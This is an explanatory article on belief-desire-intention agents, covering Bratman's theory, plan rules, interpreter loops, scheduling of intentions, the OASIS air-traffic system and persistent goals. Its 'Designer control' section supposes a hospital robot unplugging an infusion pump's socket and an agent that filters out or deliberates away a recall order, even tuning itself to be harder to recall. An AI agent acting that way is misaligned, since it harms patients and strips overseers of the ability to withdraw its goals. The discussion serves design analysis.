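# Belief-desire-intention agents and the relation between their sub-goals and the goals set by their designers

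## What a belief-desire-intention agent is

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it could pursue and what it has committed to, and uses all three to choose its actions. Researchers worked out the principles in the mid-1980s for software that must act quickly in a changing world. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues list fault diagnosis for the space shuttle, factory process control and business process management among the applications that followed. In the classic versions, people write the program's highest goals, and the program works out the intermediate ones as it runs. A designer who sets the highest goals therefore controls part of what the agent will pursue, and how large a part depends on how the agent arrives at the intermediate goals.

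The terms come from everyday talk about people, but each has a narrower sense here. A *belief* is a piece of information, possibly false, that the agent stores and acts on. A *desire* is a state of affairs the agent could pursue, and an agent's desires may conflict. A *goal* is a state or task the agent has adopted for pursuit. An *intention* is a goal the agent has committed to, together with the plans it has adopted so far to reach that goal. Rao and Georgeff (1995), who did much to formalize these notions in logic, describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's information, motivational and deliberative states.

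A program does not need a mind to have beliefs, goals and intentions in this sense. The computer scientist Michael Georgeff writes in the joint paper with Pell and colleagues that a belief can be the value of a variable or an entry in a database, a goal can be a record structure, and an intention can be a running thread that the program can interrupt. The stored goal separates such a program from ordinary software. A conventional subroutine keeps no record of why it is running, so when a step fails it cannot recover unless a programmer foresaw that failure. A program that stores its goal can look for another way to reach it, just as someone who misses a train can find another way to travel because they remember where they were going.

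### Bratman's theory of intention

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) can refer to a philosophical account of people as planners, a logic, or a family of programming frameworks (*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, 2025). Michael Bratman developed the philosophical account, which began as an argument about what an intention is.

Many philosophers had explained intention through desire and belief. On this reductive view, when someone raises an arm to hail a cab, their intention is just the right link between their desire to signal, their belief that raising an arm will do it, and the movement. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls this a "glue theory". It has trouble with intentions for the future, because there is no action yet to link to the desire and belief. Donald Davidson, who gave a well-known version of the reductive account, later recognized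 this problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009).

Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans and as a distinct state of mind. A person who wants, more than anything else, to go to the library at noon may still be weighing a concert when noon comes. Once they intend to go, they regard the question as settled and set off unless something interferes. Intentions are "conduct-controlling", in the words that Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, quotes from Bratman's book, while desires are only "potential influencers" of action. Intentions also have to fit together in a way desires do not. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes someone who wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. It is rational for this person to want both but not to intend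 both.

Bratman says people form intentions in advance because they may have little time to deliberate when the moment to act arrives, and because they need to coordinate their activities with one another and with their own later activities. An intention to fly home on Sunday evening helps with both by shaping later reasoning. The traveller now has to work out how to get to the airport. A plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so the traveller compares only a cab and a bus for speed, convenience and cost. The earlier intentions determine which options the traveller compares, but are not themselves weighed in the comparison.

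Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that intention is a separate mental state. He holds that a human intention is a desire paired with a belief about how to promote its object, placed so that the two will cause action without further reasoning. On this account, desire itself controls conduct and directs attention to means. People avoid incompatible plans because they believe they will do what they intend, and they leave settled questions alone for the same reason they leave most of their beliefs alone. He thinks his view fits one case better than Bratman's does. A woman resolves to leave her boyfriend and foresees exactly how he will plead, but changes her mind when he does. She has learned nothing new, but the vivid sight of him pleading has strengthened a desire.

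Sinhababu's argument that intentions are made of beliefs and desires has some force as psychology, but it matters much less for machines. He grants that engineers can follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made that way. A BDI program has a separate store of intentions because a developer put it there for a practical reason. Without it, a program that reconsidered every decision whenever its surroundings changed would spend its time deciding instead of acting.

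### The architecture of 1988

Bratman turned the theory into a design with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two researchers at SRI International. Their 1988 paper, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, specifies the reasoning part of an agent at a high level and leaves the algorithms to others. Its central idea is that an agent's existing plans should reduce how much it still has to think.

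Their example is an agent who plans to attend a meeting at a certain hour. The plan creates a means-end problem, since she has to work out how to get there. It also rules out incompatible options, so she need not consider anything that would keep her from arriving on time. And it supports further beliefs, because she can normally plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be at the meeting. The paper concentrates on the first two roles. Philosophers disagree more about the link to belief. According to Alonso, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will succeed, which Bratman denies.

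Plans of this kind are partial. They specify the end and leave the means open, because an agent that cannot foresee the future gains little from settling distant details. For example, someone may decide to buy a book at the bookstore and choose the route and credit card later. Partial plans also conflict less often. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan that leaves the payment method open. Pollack concluded in the later paper with Georgeff and colleagues that a machine agent that always formed complete plans would over-commit and rule out too many later options.

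Bratman and colleagues require partial plans to have means-end coherence, which keeps them from remaining mere wishes. As time passes, the agent must fill in a plan with subplans at least as extensive as it believes necessary for success. An agent who has decided to read a certain book today must settle whether to borrow it from the library or buy it at the bookstore, though she can put off the choice until further delay would endanger the plan. Because the standard is what the agent *believes* necessary, a false belief can give it an intermediate goal it does not need or leave it without one it does need.

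The design has stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a plan library, which holds the recipes the agent knows. In later programs each recipe is a plan rule, stating which event it answers, when it applies and which steps to take. Several processes work on these stores:

- The *means-end reasoner* takes each partial plan and proposes ways of completing it, such as the library and the bookstore. Means-end reasoning is working out how to reach a goal already adopted.
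- The *opportunity analyser* responds to changes in the environment. It proposes options that need not be means to anything the agent already intends, such as an unexpected chance to satisfy a desire or a way to avoid a threat.
- The *compatibility filter* checks every proposed option against existing plans and passes on those that fit.
- The *filter override* runs alongside the compatibility filter. It holds a set of conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it conflicts with a plan.
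- *Deliberation*, which is deciding which goals to adopt, weighs the options that reach it and produces intentions.

The agent does not deliberate about an option that fails the compatibility filter and triggers no override, however good the option may be. If the option does trigger the override, the agent compares it with the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the old intention. The filter must take little computation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two activities overlap in time and place. They accept that keeping computation low may make the filter "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

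Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to examine how sensitive the override should be. Rosie sets out with a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but on arrival discovers that the contrast is off. Turning up the contrast conflicts with the intention to replace the tube, but the override fires, Rosie reconsiders, and the effort saved easily justifies the time spent reconsidering. Suppose instead that the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie compares repair with replacement at length and finds repair slightly better, when it could have replaced the tube and moved on to the next job sooner. In another version, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind on the spot and ignores it. That is a mistake only if the spare is better and comparing the tubes would have taken little effort. Bratman and colleagues call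 reconsidering "cautious" and pressing on "bold". No setting of the override avoids every mistake, because making it less sensitive reduces wasted caution but raises the risk of harmful boldness, and making it more sensitive does the opposite. They leave the tuning to the robot's designer.

Only two of these processes propose anything. The means-end reasoner starts from an end the agent already intends, so any goal it adds is a means to that end. Rao and Georgeff (2013) describe this process in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991. A prior intention leads the agent to list the means, deliberation picks the best, and the agent commits to it by forming a new intention. Only the opportunity analyser can propose an end unconnected with any current intention. The agent still judges the proposal by desires it already has, and many of the analyser's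 proposals will be modest. For example, it proposed that Rosie use the contrast knob, which was a cheaper way of doing the job Rosie had come to do.

The 1988 design is one of several BDI models. Pollack, writing with Georgeff and colleagues, distinguishes it from the Procedural Reasoning System, a programming environment for BDI applications that runs in a loop, detecting events and choosing plans. Developers can use that system to build an agent whether or not the agent follows Bratman's ideas about commitment.

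### Top-level goals and sub-goals

A *top-level goal* serves none of the agent's other goals, and the intention the agent adopts for it is a *top-level intention*. A *sub-goal*, or intermediate goal, is one the agent adopts because it helps to reach another goal, called its *parent goal*. A sub-goal can have sub-goals of its own.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define plans and intentions formally. They write a plan as $\pi = (\tau, \gamma, \beta)$, where $\tau$ is the event that triggers it, $\gamma$ is the condition under which it applies and $\beta$ is its body, a sequence of actions and sub-intentions. When an event matches $\tau$ and the robot's beliefs satisfy $\gamma$, the robot adopts the plan as an intention. If $\pi_i$ appears in the body of another intention $\pi_j$, then $\pi_j$ is its direct parent; an intention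 with no parent is a root intention. This definition depends only on position in the hierarchy, so a root intention could come from a user's order, the developer's code or the agent's own opportunity analyser.

Their robots have a fixed set of tasks and adopt every desire as a goal at once. Wang and colleagues describe this simplification as common in BDI applications. An agent programmed this way does not choose which desires to pursue, so whoever writes its list of desires also sets its top-level goals.

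An agent's sub-goals can still surprise people. In the opening scenario of a paper by Wang and colleagues, a user asks a kitchen robot to clear the cups from the table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table but goes to open the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door while holding cups. The researchers showed 33 volunteers similar scenarios and asked them to rate possible explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the high-level goal averaged 1.59, and those that named the circumstances behind the robot's choice averaged 4.38. The volunteers already knew the task, which must account for part of the low score. But they still wanted an explanation, so knowing the robot's top-level goal had not been enough for them to follow its sub-goals.

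The running example is a hospital robot whose top-level goal is to deliver a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. It believes that its battery is too low for the trip and that the laboratory door is shut, so it adopts two sub-goals that nobody asked for, a charged battery and an open door. If it believed the door was already open, it would not adopt the second sub-goal.

In the 1988 design, the means-end reasoner might propose charging at the dock beside the ward or at another dock two floors down. The compatibility filter removes the distant dock because going there would make the sample late. The robot then detects a spill in the corridor, and the opportunity analyser proposes mopping it up, which would satisfy a desire for clean floors but not help the delivery. Mopping would also make the sample late, so the filter rejects it. The robot drives on unless its designer has listed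 spills as a condition for overriding the filter.

### Three parts of designer control

*Designer control* is the designer's power to set the agent's top-level goals, to limit the means it uses, and to change or withdraw its goals later. A designer can have some of these powers without the others. Suppose the hospital robot has exactly the goal its developer chose, and its plan rule for charging is to use the nearest socket. It may use the socket that the ward keeps for an infusion pump. The developer could limit its means by confining it to its own docks and to doors that its badge opens. Even then, a nurse who learns that the doctor has cancelled the test might have no way to call the robot back.

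*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) names three places in a BDI design where developers can build in checks. Adoption filters determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval. They can apply to both top-level goals and sub-goals. Execution monitors track whether circumstances still support an intention, and can also detect conflicts with policy while the agent is acting. Reconsideration policies specify how often the agent re-plans and which signals trigger re-planning. These policies do not by themselves let a designer change the agent's goals, since an agent may reconsider often but never in response to its designer.

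The compatibility filter of 1988 has a different purpose from an adoption filter. It is meant to save computation by ruling out options that are inconsistent with the agent's existing plans. Taking the infusion pump's socket is consistent with delivering a blood sample, so the filter would allow it. Any limit on the means an agent may use has to come from somewhere else, such as the plan library or an explicit prohibition.

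Withdrawal is a harder problem in this design. An order to turn back is incompatible with the delivery plan, so if the robot treats it as one more option, the filter will discard it unless the override includes a condition for such orders. Even then, the robot could deliberate and decide to continue the delivery. A designer who wants a dependable recall has to build in either an override that deliberation cannot reverse or a channel outside the agent's reasoning. In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggest that one might eventually want the agent to adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation. That would be sensible for Rosie and the picture tubes. But if the hospital robot's recall condition were among those thresholds, the robot could make itself harder to recall just by trying to save time.

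## How the agent turns a top-level goal into sub-goals

The 1988 design named the processes an agent needs but did not specify the algorithms. The programs that followed use an *interpreter*, a loop that picks up events, finds plans for them and carries out the plans one step at a time. This loop creates sub-goals from the plan library, which the developer writes in full in classic systems.

### Plan rules

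Airiau, in *BDI programming*, a set of lecture slides, writes a plan rule as

$$e : \psi \leftarrow P$$

These are the triggering event, context condition and body that Wang and colleagues wrote as $(\tau, \gamma, \beta)$. The hospital robot might have this rule:

*deliver sample : battery low, door shut ← !battery charged; drive to laboratory; !door open; hand over sample*

Each sub-goal begins with an exclamation mark. The robot can perform the other steps directly, but for a sub-goal it has to find another rule. If its battery were full and the door open, it would need a different delivery rule whose body contains neither sub-goal.

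The belief that a door is shut leads to the sub-goal of opening it only because a developer wrote that connection into a rule. The means-end reasoner described in 1988 was supposed to propose ways of completing a plan, but in classic BDI programs the developer works out most of these in advance and the agent looks them up.

### The interpreter loop

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), describe the loop as seven procedures that repeat for as long as the agent runs:

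1. The option generator reads the queue of events and returns a list of options for responding to them.
2. The deliberator selects some of the options.
3. The interpreter adds the selected options to the agent's intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action at this moment, the agent performs it.
5. Any external events that have occurred in the meantime join the queue.
6. The agent drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled.
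7. It drops those that have become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff call this version an idealization. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no program can fully compute. Even a more modest theorem prover might take unlimited time to answer, while the world kept changing. Their practical version, a simplified form of the Procedural Reasoning System, keeps the loop but restricts what goes into it. The agent stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if". Its options come from stored plans, and each intention is a stack of plans.

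De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey from 2020, reduce the loop to four lines:

```
Ev  ← UpdateEvents(Ev)
Bel ← UpdateBeliefs(Ev, Bel)
Int ← SelectPlans(Ev, Bel, PLib, Int)
Ev  ← ExecuteIntention(Int, Ev)
```

The agent updates its event queue and then its beliefs. It then uses the plan library to choose plans for the new events, and finally executes one step of one intention. That step may be an action in the world, or it may add a new sub-goal to the event queue.

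In the third line, the kind of event determines where the chosen plan goes. An external event, such as a nurse's order or a change that a sensor detects, starts a new intention with the plan at its root. A sub-goal is an internal event that the agent posts while executing a plan. The plan for the sub-goal goes on top of the intention it came from, so the stack records what each sub-goal is for. The lower plan waits until the upper one has finished.

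To choose a plan, the agent first searches its library for *relevant* rules, whose trigger matches the event, and then keeps the *applicable* ones, whose context condition holds according to its current beliefs (Logan, *Future Directions in Agent Programming*). It does this only when the sub-goal comes up, because in a changing world an earlier choice might rest on beliefs that are no longer true. If several rules remain, in many languages the agent picks one arbitrarily or by its order in the program, according to de Silva and colleagues, so the order in which a developer wrote the rules can determine which sub-goals the agent adopts.

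### A delivery, cycle by cycle

Suppose the robot's library holds five rules. The developer has listed D1 first because they would rather have the robot hand samples to a person than leave them in a hatch.

| Rule | Event | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | deliver sample | battery low, door shut | !battery charged; drive to laboratory; !door open; hand over sample |
| D2 | deliver sample | hatch unlocked | drive to laboratory hatch; pass sample through |
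| C1 | battery charged | ward dock free | charge at ward dock |
| C2 | battery charged | lift dock free | charge at dock by the lifts |
| O1 | door open | door shut | show badge to door reader |

In the table below, a nurse orders a delivery. When a plan fails in this example, its goal goes back into the event queue, which is a simple way to program a retry.

| Cycle | New beliefs | Event queue | Intention stack, bottom to top | Step executed |
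|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | battery low, door shut, both docks free, hatch unlocked | deliver sample (external) | D1 | post sub-goal *battery charged* |
| 2 | none | battery charged (sub-goal) | D1, C1 | charge at ward dock: fails |
| 3 | ward dock out of order | battery charged (retry) | D1, C2 | charge at lift dock: succeeds |
| 4 | battery full | empty | D1 | drive to laboratory |
| 5 | at laboratory door | empty | D1 | post sub-goal *door open* |
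| 6 | none | door open (sub-goal) | D1, O1 | show badge: fails |
| 7 | badge refused | deliver sample (retry) | D2 | drive to hatch |

When the ward dock gives no current, the robot still has the sub-goal of a charged battery, so it looks for another rule with the same trigger and finds C2. The delivery plan underneath is unaffected. When the robot fails to open the door, however, the library has no second rule for opening it, so D1, the plan that needed the door open, fails too, and the sub-goal of an open door is dropped with it. The robot goes back to the delivery goal and turns to D2, which it has not yet tried. In an eighth cycle it passes the sample through the hatch. If someone had locked the hatch, the robot would have run out of rules and the delivery would have failed.

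The developer wrote every step the robot took, but may not have foreseen this sequence of a dock that didn't work, a rejected badge and a sample left in a hatch.

### How languages recover from failure

When a rule fails, languages such as CAN, JACK and RAE automatically try another and, if none works, backtrack to the parent goal. De Silva and colleagues note that the backtracking can continue up to the top-level goal. JACK can check the context conditions of the alternative rules when the goal first comes up and store the applicable ones for later, whereas CAN and RAE check them after a failure. If a technician locked the hatch while the robot was charging, a robot that made only the early check would still drive to the hatch.

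In Jason, another well-known BDI language, the developer programs how the agent recovers from a failed plan. When the plan for a goal $e$ fails, Jason suspends the intention and posts a "goal deletion" event, written $-!e$. This event can trigger a failure rule, which typically cleans up and may then post the goal again. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Multiagent Systems*, give the example of an agent whose goal g1 leads to g2, and so on down to g5, where only g3 has a failure rule. When g5 fails, g4 fails too, and the agent resumes at g3. The developer's placement of failure rules therefore determines how much work the agent abandons before it tries something else.

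Two other languages, 3APL and Jadex, have rules that can replace a failed step and some or all of the steps after it while the agent is running. These rules can take into account the remaining steps of the intention, which ordinary plan rules cannot do because those steps are not among the agent's beliefs.

### Sub-goals that become separate intentions

A Jason developer can also write $!!e$ in place of $!e$. Given the plan $!!e;\ a_1;\ a_2$, the agent starts $e$ as a new intention and goes on to $a_1$ without waiting. The plan for $e$ may run before, during or after the two actions, and its failure does not cause the plan that posted $e$ to fail.

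This is useful when a sub-goal is helpful but not essential. The hospital robot could call the lift while it is still loading the sample. If the call does not go through, the robot can press the button when it reaches the lift, so the failed call should not make the delivery fail.

The drawback is that the stack no longer records what the sub-goal is for. The lift call has no parent, so by Wang and colleagues' definition it is a root intention, like the delivery, even though nobody gave the robot the top-level goal of calling lifts. An engineer who listed the robot's root intentions to find out what people had told it to do would wrongly include the lift call. If the nurse cancelled the delivery, the lift would still come unless the developer had written code to cancel the call too.

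### Collisions between intentions

An agent with several intentions also has to decide which to advance in each cycle. It can finish them one at a time, in order of arrival, or take one step of each in turn, which programmers call *round robin*. Both methods ignore how the steps affect one another. Winikoff (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, called the leading platforms "surprisingly naive" because Jason, JACK, 2APL and many others did not check for interactions between goals. These platforms had no equivalent, for goals, of the compatibility filter in the 1988 design.

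*Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) illustrates the problem using a Mars rover with two intentions. To perform a rock experiment, it collects a sample ($a_1$) and analyses it ($a_2$). To upload an image, it compresses the image ($b_1$) and transmits it ($b_2$). Analysing the sample overwrites the memory that holds the image, so $b_1$ must come before $a_2$. Transmitting turns the rover away from the rock, so $a_1$ must come before $b_2$.

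The four steps can interleave in six ways. Two of these finish one plan before starting the other, and both fail. In one, the experiment destroys the image, and in the other, the upload moves the rover out of position. The other four work. A scheduler that treats each plan as a single block therefore cannot achieve both goals, although each plan works on its own.

Developers can prevent such collisions by hand. The Jason documentation describes a pattern in which a *wait* instruction pauses the plan for one goal until the agent perceives the result of another. Jason and 2APL also let developers mark a sequence of steps as atomic, so that no other intention can interrupt it. Logan objects that a programmer can hardly foresee every interaction, and that running intentions one at a time may make the agent too slow to respond.

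#### Summary information

Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, proposed a method for an agent to check for conflicts before it pursues a goal. The method uses a *goal-plan tree*, which has the top-level goal at the root, the plans for achieving it on the next level, the sub-goals of each plan below that, and so on. The tree includes every way of reaching the goal in the agent's plan library.

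As Yao and Logan describe the method, a program passes information about conditions and effects up the tree. If both plans for a goal drain the battery, pursuing the goal will definitely drain it. If only one does, the goal may drain it. The agent uses these summaries to protect any condition that one step has established and a later step needs. When a new goal would destroy such a condition, the agent delays the intention containing that goal until the later step no longer needs the condition. But the method interleaves whole plans, so it has no solution for the rover.

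#### Simulated interleavings

Yao and Logan's own scheduler, SA, works at the level of single actions. Before each choice, it builds a search tree of possible interleavings. In each round, it selects a promising branch, extends it by one step and then runs several random simulations of the remaining steps of all the intentions. Each simulation ends when the agent has achieved every goal or cannot continue. After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the step that led to the best outcome.

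The best outcome is the one that achieves the most top-level goals. Ties go to the fairest interleaving. If $r_i$ is the number of cycles between adopting goal $i$ and achieving it, and $\bar{r}$ is the average over $n$ goals, then the variance is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

and fairness is $1/v$. When the environment changes quickly, SA breaks ties first in favour of intentions that a change is more likely to block.

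Yao and Logan randomly generated 50 sets of ten goal-plan trees for the tests. Each tree was five levels deep and had at most two plans per goal. All ten trees in a set shared 20 environment variables, so an action in one intention could undo a condition that another needed. Any single tree could be achieved on its own in an unchanging environment, so failures there came from intentions interfering with one another. SA ran 100 rounds with ten simulations each. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten, in trees where every sub-goal's plans depended on the effects of earlier steps.

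| Test | Round robin | One at a time | Summary information | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for every goal | 2.82 | 10 | 9.72 | 10 |
| 75% chance that a goal has only one plan | 2.12 | 7.36 | 8.52 | 10 |
| The same, with five actions per plan instead of three | 1.32 | 6.52 | 8.30 | 10 |
| Two plans for every goal, about two outside changes per cycle | 1.00 | 3.28 | not tested | 9.08 |

In the first row, running intentions one at a time also achieved all ten goals, but some waited far longer than others, with a variance of 1,856, compared with 373 for summary information and 19 for SA. In the changing environment, the best alternative to SA was a scheduler that always favours the intention most vulnerable to outside changes, which achieved 8.56 goals.

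The scores for round robin, Jason's default, probably exaggerate the trouble that real Jason agents have. The effects of the actions were random, and a developer would normally notice such clashes and guard against them. In a more realistic test, with ten requests to a lift in a ten-storey building, round robin achieved 1.10 goals on average while the other three methods achieved all ten. Under round robin, one intention would move the lift before the passengers of another could board. A developer would have to write code to prevent this, which SA makes unnecessary. SA took 35 milliseconds to schedule ten intentions with 150 actions in total.

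In return, the developer has to state the preconditions and effects of every action. SA then chooses the plan for each sub-goal and the order of the steps, and the only choice it does not make is which top-level goals to pursue. The search considers only the conditions someone has written down. If the hospital robot's rule for using a wall socket does not mention the infusion pump, a schedule that unplugs the pump will score as well as one that leaves it plugged in.

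### Goals with conditions attached

The goals so far have been states to reach, such as an open door. Yao, Alechina and Logan, in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), extend the simulation method to goals that also restrict what happens on the way. They use three operators from temporal logic. $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some future point, $G\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at all future points, and $\psi\,U\,\varphi$ means that $\psi$ holds until $\varphi$ does. A rover that must reach a cell of a grid without falling into a hole has the goal

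$$\neg\text{hole}\ U\ \text{at}(x,y)$$

Such a goal can be a top-level goal or a sub-goal inside a plan. The part about holes has no plan of its own; it restricts which other plans the agent chooses and how it executes them. The agent tracks progress on each goal with a *reward machine*, a small state diagram. For this goal, the machine starts in a waiting state. It moves to a success state, with a reward of 1, when the rover arrives, or to a failure state, with a reward of minus infinity, if the rover falls into a hole.

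Each level of the intention stack holds a goal, its machine and the plan in use, and every new observation updates all the levels. If another intention brings the rover to the right cell, the agent counts the sub-goal as achieved.

Yao and colleagues tested this on a grid of 21 by 21 cells with ten holes. The rover's battery allowed 50 actions, and the rover could recharge once at its base in the centre. It had between 8 and 15 soil experiments to perform and had to finish at base without ever running flat. With up to 11 experiments, it completed them all. With 15, it averaged 14.5, though some of the random layouts may not have allowed all 15. Any run in which the rover fell into a hole or ran flat would have scored minus infinity, so these averages mean that neither happened in any of the 50 runs at each setting.

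None of the rover's movement plans accounted for the holes, and the scheduler avoided the holes by simulating the outcome of each available plan. A developer could therefore reuse an ordinary movement plan and state the restriction once, in the goal, without rewriting every plan that might violate it. The developer could also use plans that a program had learned. But the method needs an accurate model. The rover's actions always had their expected effects, but few hospital corridors are that predictable.

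### OASIS at Sydney airport

In the early 1990s the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute used the Procedural Reasoning System to build OASIS, an air-traffic management system for Sydney airport, where up to 60 aircraft an hour could land in good weather. A controller called the Flow Director arranged the aircraft in order by asking pilots to change speed, alter their path or circle in a holding pattern. OASIS calculated a landing order and suggested instructions. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a design with one agent for each approaching aircraft and five global agents, including a sequencer that assigned landing times and one that modelled the wind.

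One of the aircraft agent's rules, which Ljungberg and Lucas print as a diagram, fits the pattern $e : \psi \leftarrow P$:

*aircraft reaches checkpoint : expected time and permitted deviation known ← calculate deviation; if it exceeds the limit, !new plan constructed*

A change in the agent's beliefs triggers the rule, so the rule starts a new intention. If the aircraft is too early or too late, the agent adopts the sub-goal of constructing a new plan. Ljungberg and Lucas note that the system can respond to changes in this way with plans that are not means to anything it already intends. In the 1988 design, the opportunity analyser proposed such options.

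In their worked example, three aircraft would reach a single runway at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, but landings must be three minutes apart. The sequencer compares possible schedules and assigns 01:00, 01:03 and 01:06, for a total delay of four minutes. The agent for the second aircraft, N, must then delay it by one minute. It finds that N could fly an extra 7.5 nautical miles or descend at 280 knots instead of 300. It rules out a holding pattern, which normally takes at least four minutes. The Flow Director chooses the lower speed.

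Aircraft N then passes a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent detects the delay and changes the recommended speed back to 300 knots, which still gets N to the runway at 01:03. If N had been too late for that, the agent would have had to ask the sequencer for a new landing time, and the aircraft behind would have needed one too. Similarly, at its docks and at the laboratory door, the hospital robot looked for another way to reach its current goal and returned to the goal one level up only when there was none.

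The developers restricted the agents' options through the plan library. An aircraft could meet an early landing time by flying low at full speed, but Rao and Georgeff report that the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so an agent could not choose a wasteful descent. The planning component also had to respect airport procedures such as noise limits and curfews, and a separate global agent checked that no proposed instruction would bring aircraft too close together.

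Rao and Georgeff describe 1995 trials in which up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once, using live radar data. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a later description of the project, reports that the prototype completed its operational tests in April of that year. The trials are good evidence that the interpreter could keep up with a busy airport, but weaker evidence about agents that act on their own, because the Flow Director chose among the system's suggestions and could issue different instructions.

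### What the developer wrote and what the agent chose

Logan argues that BDI languages do little more than select stored plans to suit the circumstances and give some help when a plan fails. Developers usually have to program the rest, including how the agent chooses which intention to pursue next and when it gives up a goal. When the agent makes more of these decisions itself, the developer decides less of its behaviour in advance.

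| System | What the developer wrote | What the agent chose as it ran | What other people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | the five rules and their order | when to adopt each sub-goal, which dock to use, when to switch to the hatch | the nurse ordered the delivery |
| Rover with simulated interleavings | the plans, and the preconditions and effects of each action | the plan for each sub-goal and the order of steps across all intentions | whoever operates the rover sets its experiments |
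| OASIS aircraft agent | the planning strategies, the permitted trajectories and the limits on instructions | which changes of speed or path to suggest, when to revise them, when to ask for a new landing time | the Flow Director picked or overrode the instructions |

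## How a sub-goal depends on the goal it serves

When the hospital robot abandoned the plan that needed the laboratory door open, it also dropped the sub-goal of having the door open, because the interpreter kept both in the same stack. The stack does not settle every case. Suppose a nurse cancels the delivery while the robot is driving to a charging dock. The battery is still low and the dock still works, so the sub-goal itself is unchanged, but the reason for it is gone.

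Logicians and language designers have tied sub-goals to their reasons by writing the reason into the definition of the goal, by storing the sub-goal and its parent as a single entry, or by running the sub-goal's program inside the parent's.

### Persistent goals and their reasons

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define intention in terms of belief and goal, and focus on the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In their logic, a possible world is one complete course of events. The agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Its goals are whatever is true in every world it has chosen, and it can choose only among the worlds it considers possible, a constraint called *realism*.

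A *persistent goal* is a goal with a lasting commitment. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis on the theory, gives the definition as

$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(x,p)\ \equiv\ &\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\ p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\ \wedge\\ &\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\ p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

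In words, agent $x$ has the goal that $p$ become true later, believes that $p$ is false now, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true. The box means "always", and $\text{BEFORE}(a,b)$ means that if $b$ ever comes true, $a$ comes true first.

If a full battery is a persistent goal of the hospital robot, the nurse's cancellation makes no difference. The robot believes neither that its battery is full nor that it can never be full, so it drives on to the dock. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical, and defined a *relativised* persistent goal to soften it. The new definition adds a condition $q$ to the last clause:

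$$\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\ p)\big)$$

The agent may now also give up $p$ once it believes that $q$ is false. Khan (2018) explains in *Rational Agents* that $p$ is typically a means to $q$, or that $q$ is the intention of another agent who asked for $p$.

To make the delivery the parent goal, the condition $q$ has to be "the robot has the goal of delivering the sample", which is true while the delivery is under way and becomes false when the robot gives it up. If $q$ were "the sample is at the laboratory", it would be false from the start, and the robot could drop the sub-goal of a full battery as soon as it had adopted it. A developer can build a chain in this way, making a free dock relative to the goal of a full battery, and a full battery relative to the goal of delivery. The delivery has no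 parent goal, but it can still have a reason, such as "the nurse wants the sample delivered".

Believing that $q$ is false only permits the agent to drop the goal, while either of the other two beliefs forces it to. An agent that believes $p$ is already true cannot keep $p$ as something to bring about later, because $p$ is true now in every world it can choose. An agent that believes $p$ will never be true has no world to choose in which $p$ happens. The formula requires only that the agent hold one of the three beliefs before it drops the goal, so an agent that believes $q$ is false can still keep the sub-goal. A developer who wants the robot to stop charging after a cancellation has to add a rule that makes it stop.

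Under this definition, whether a goal is persistent also depends on what the agent will do later. Khan points out that nobody can tell whether an agent has a persistent goal until the agent drops it. An engineer can find the goal of a full battery in the robot's memory, but has to study the program's rules for dropping goals to learn whether that goal is persistent.

#### Commitment without action

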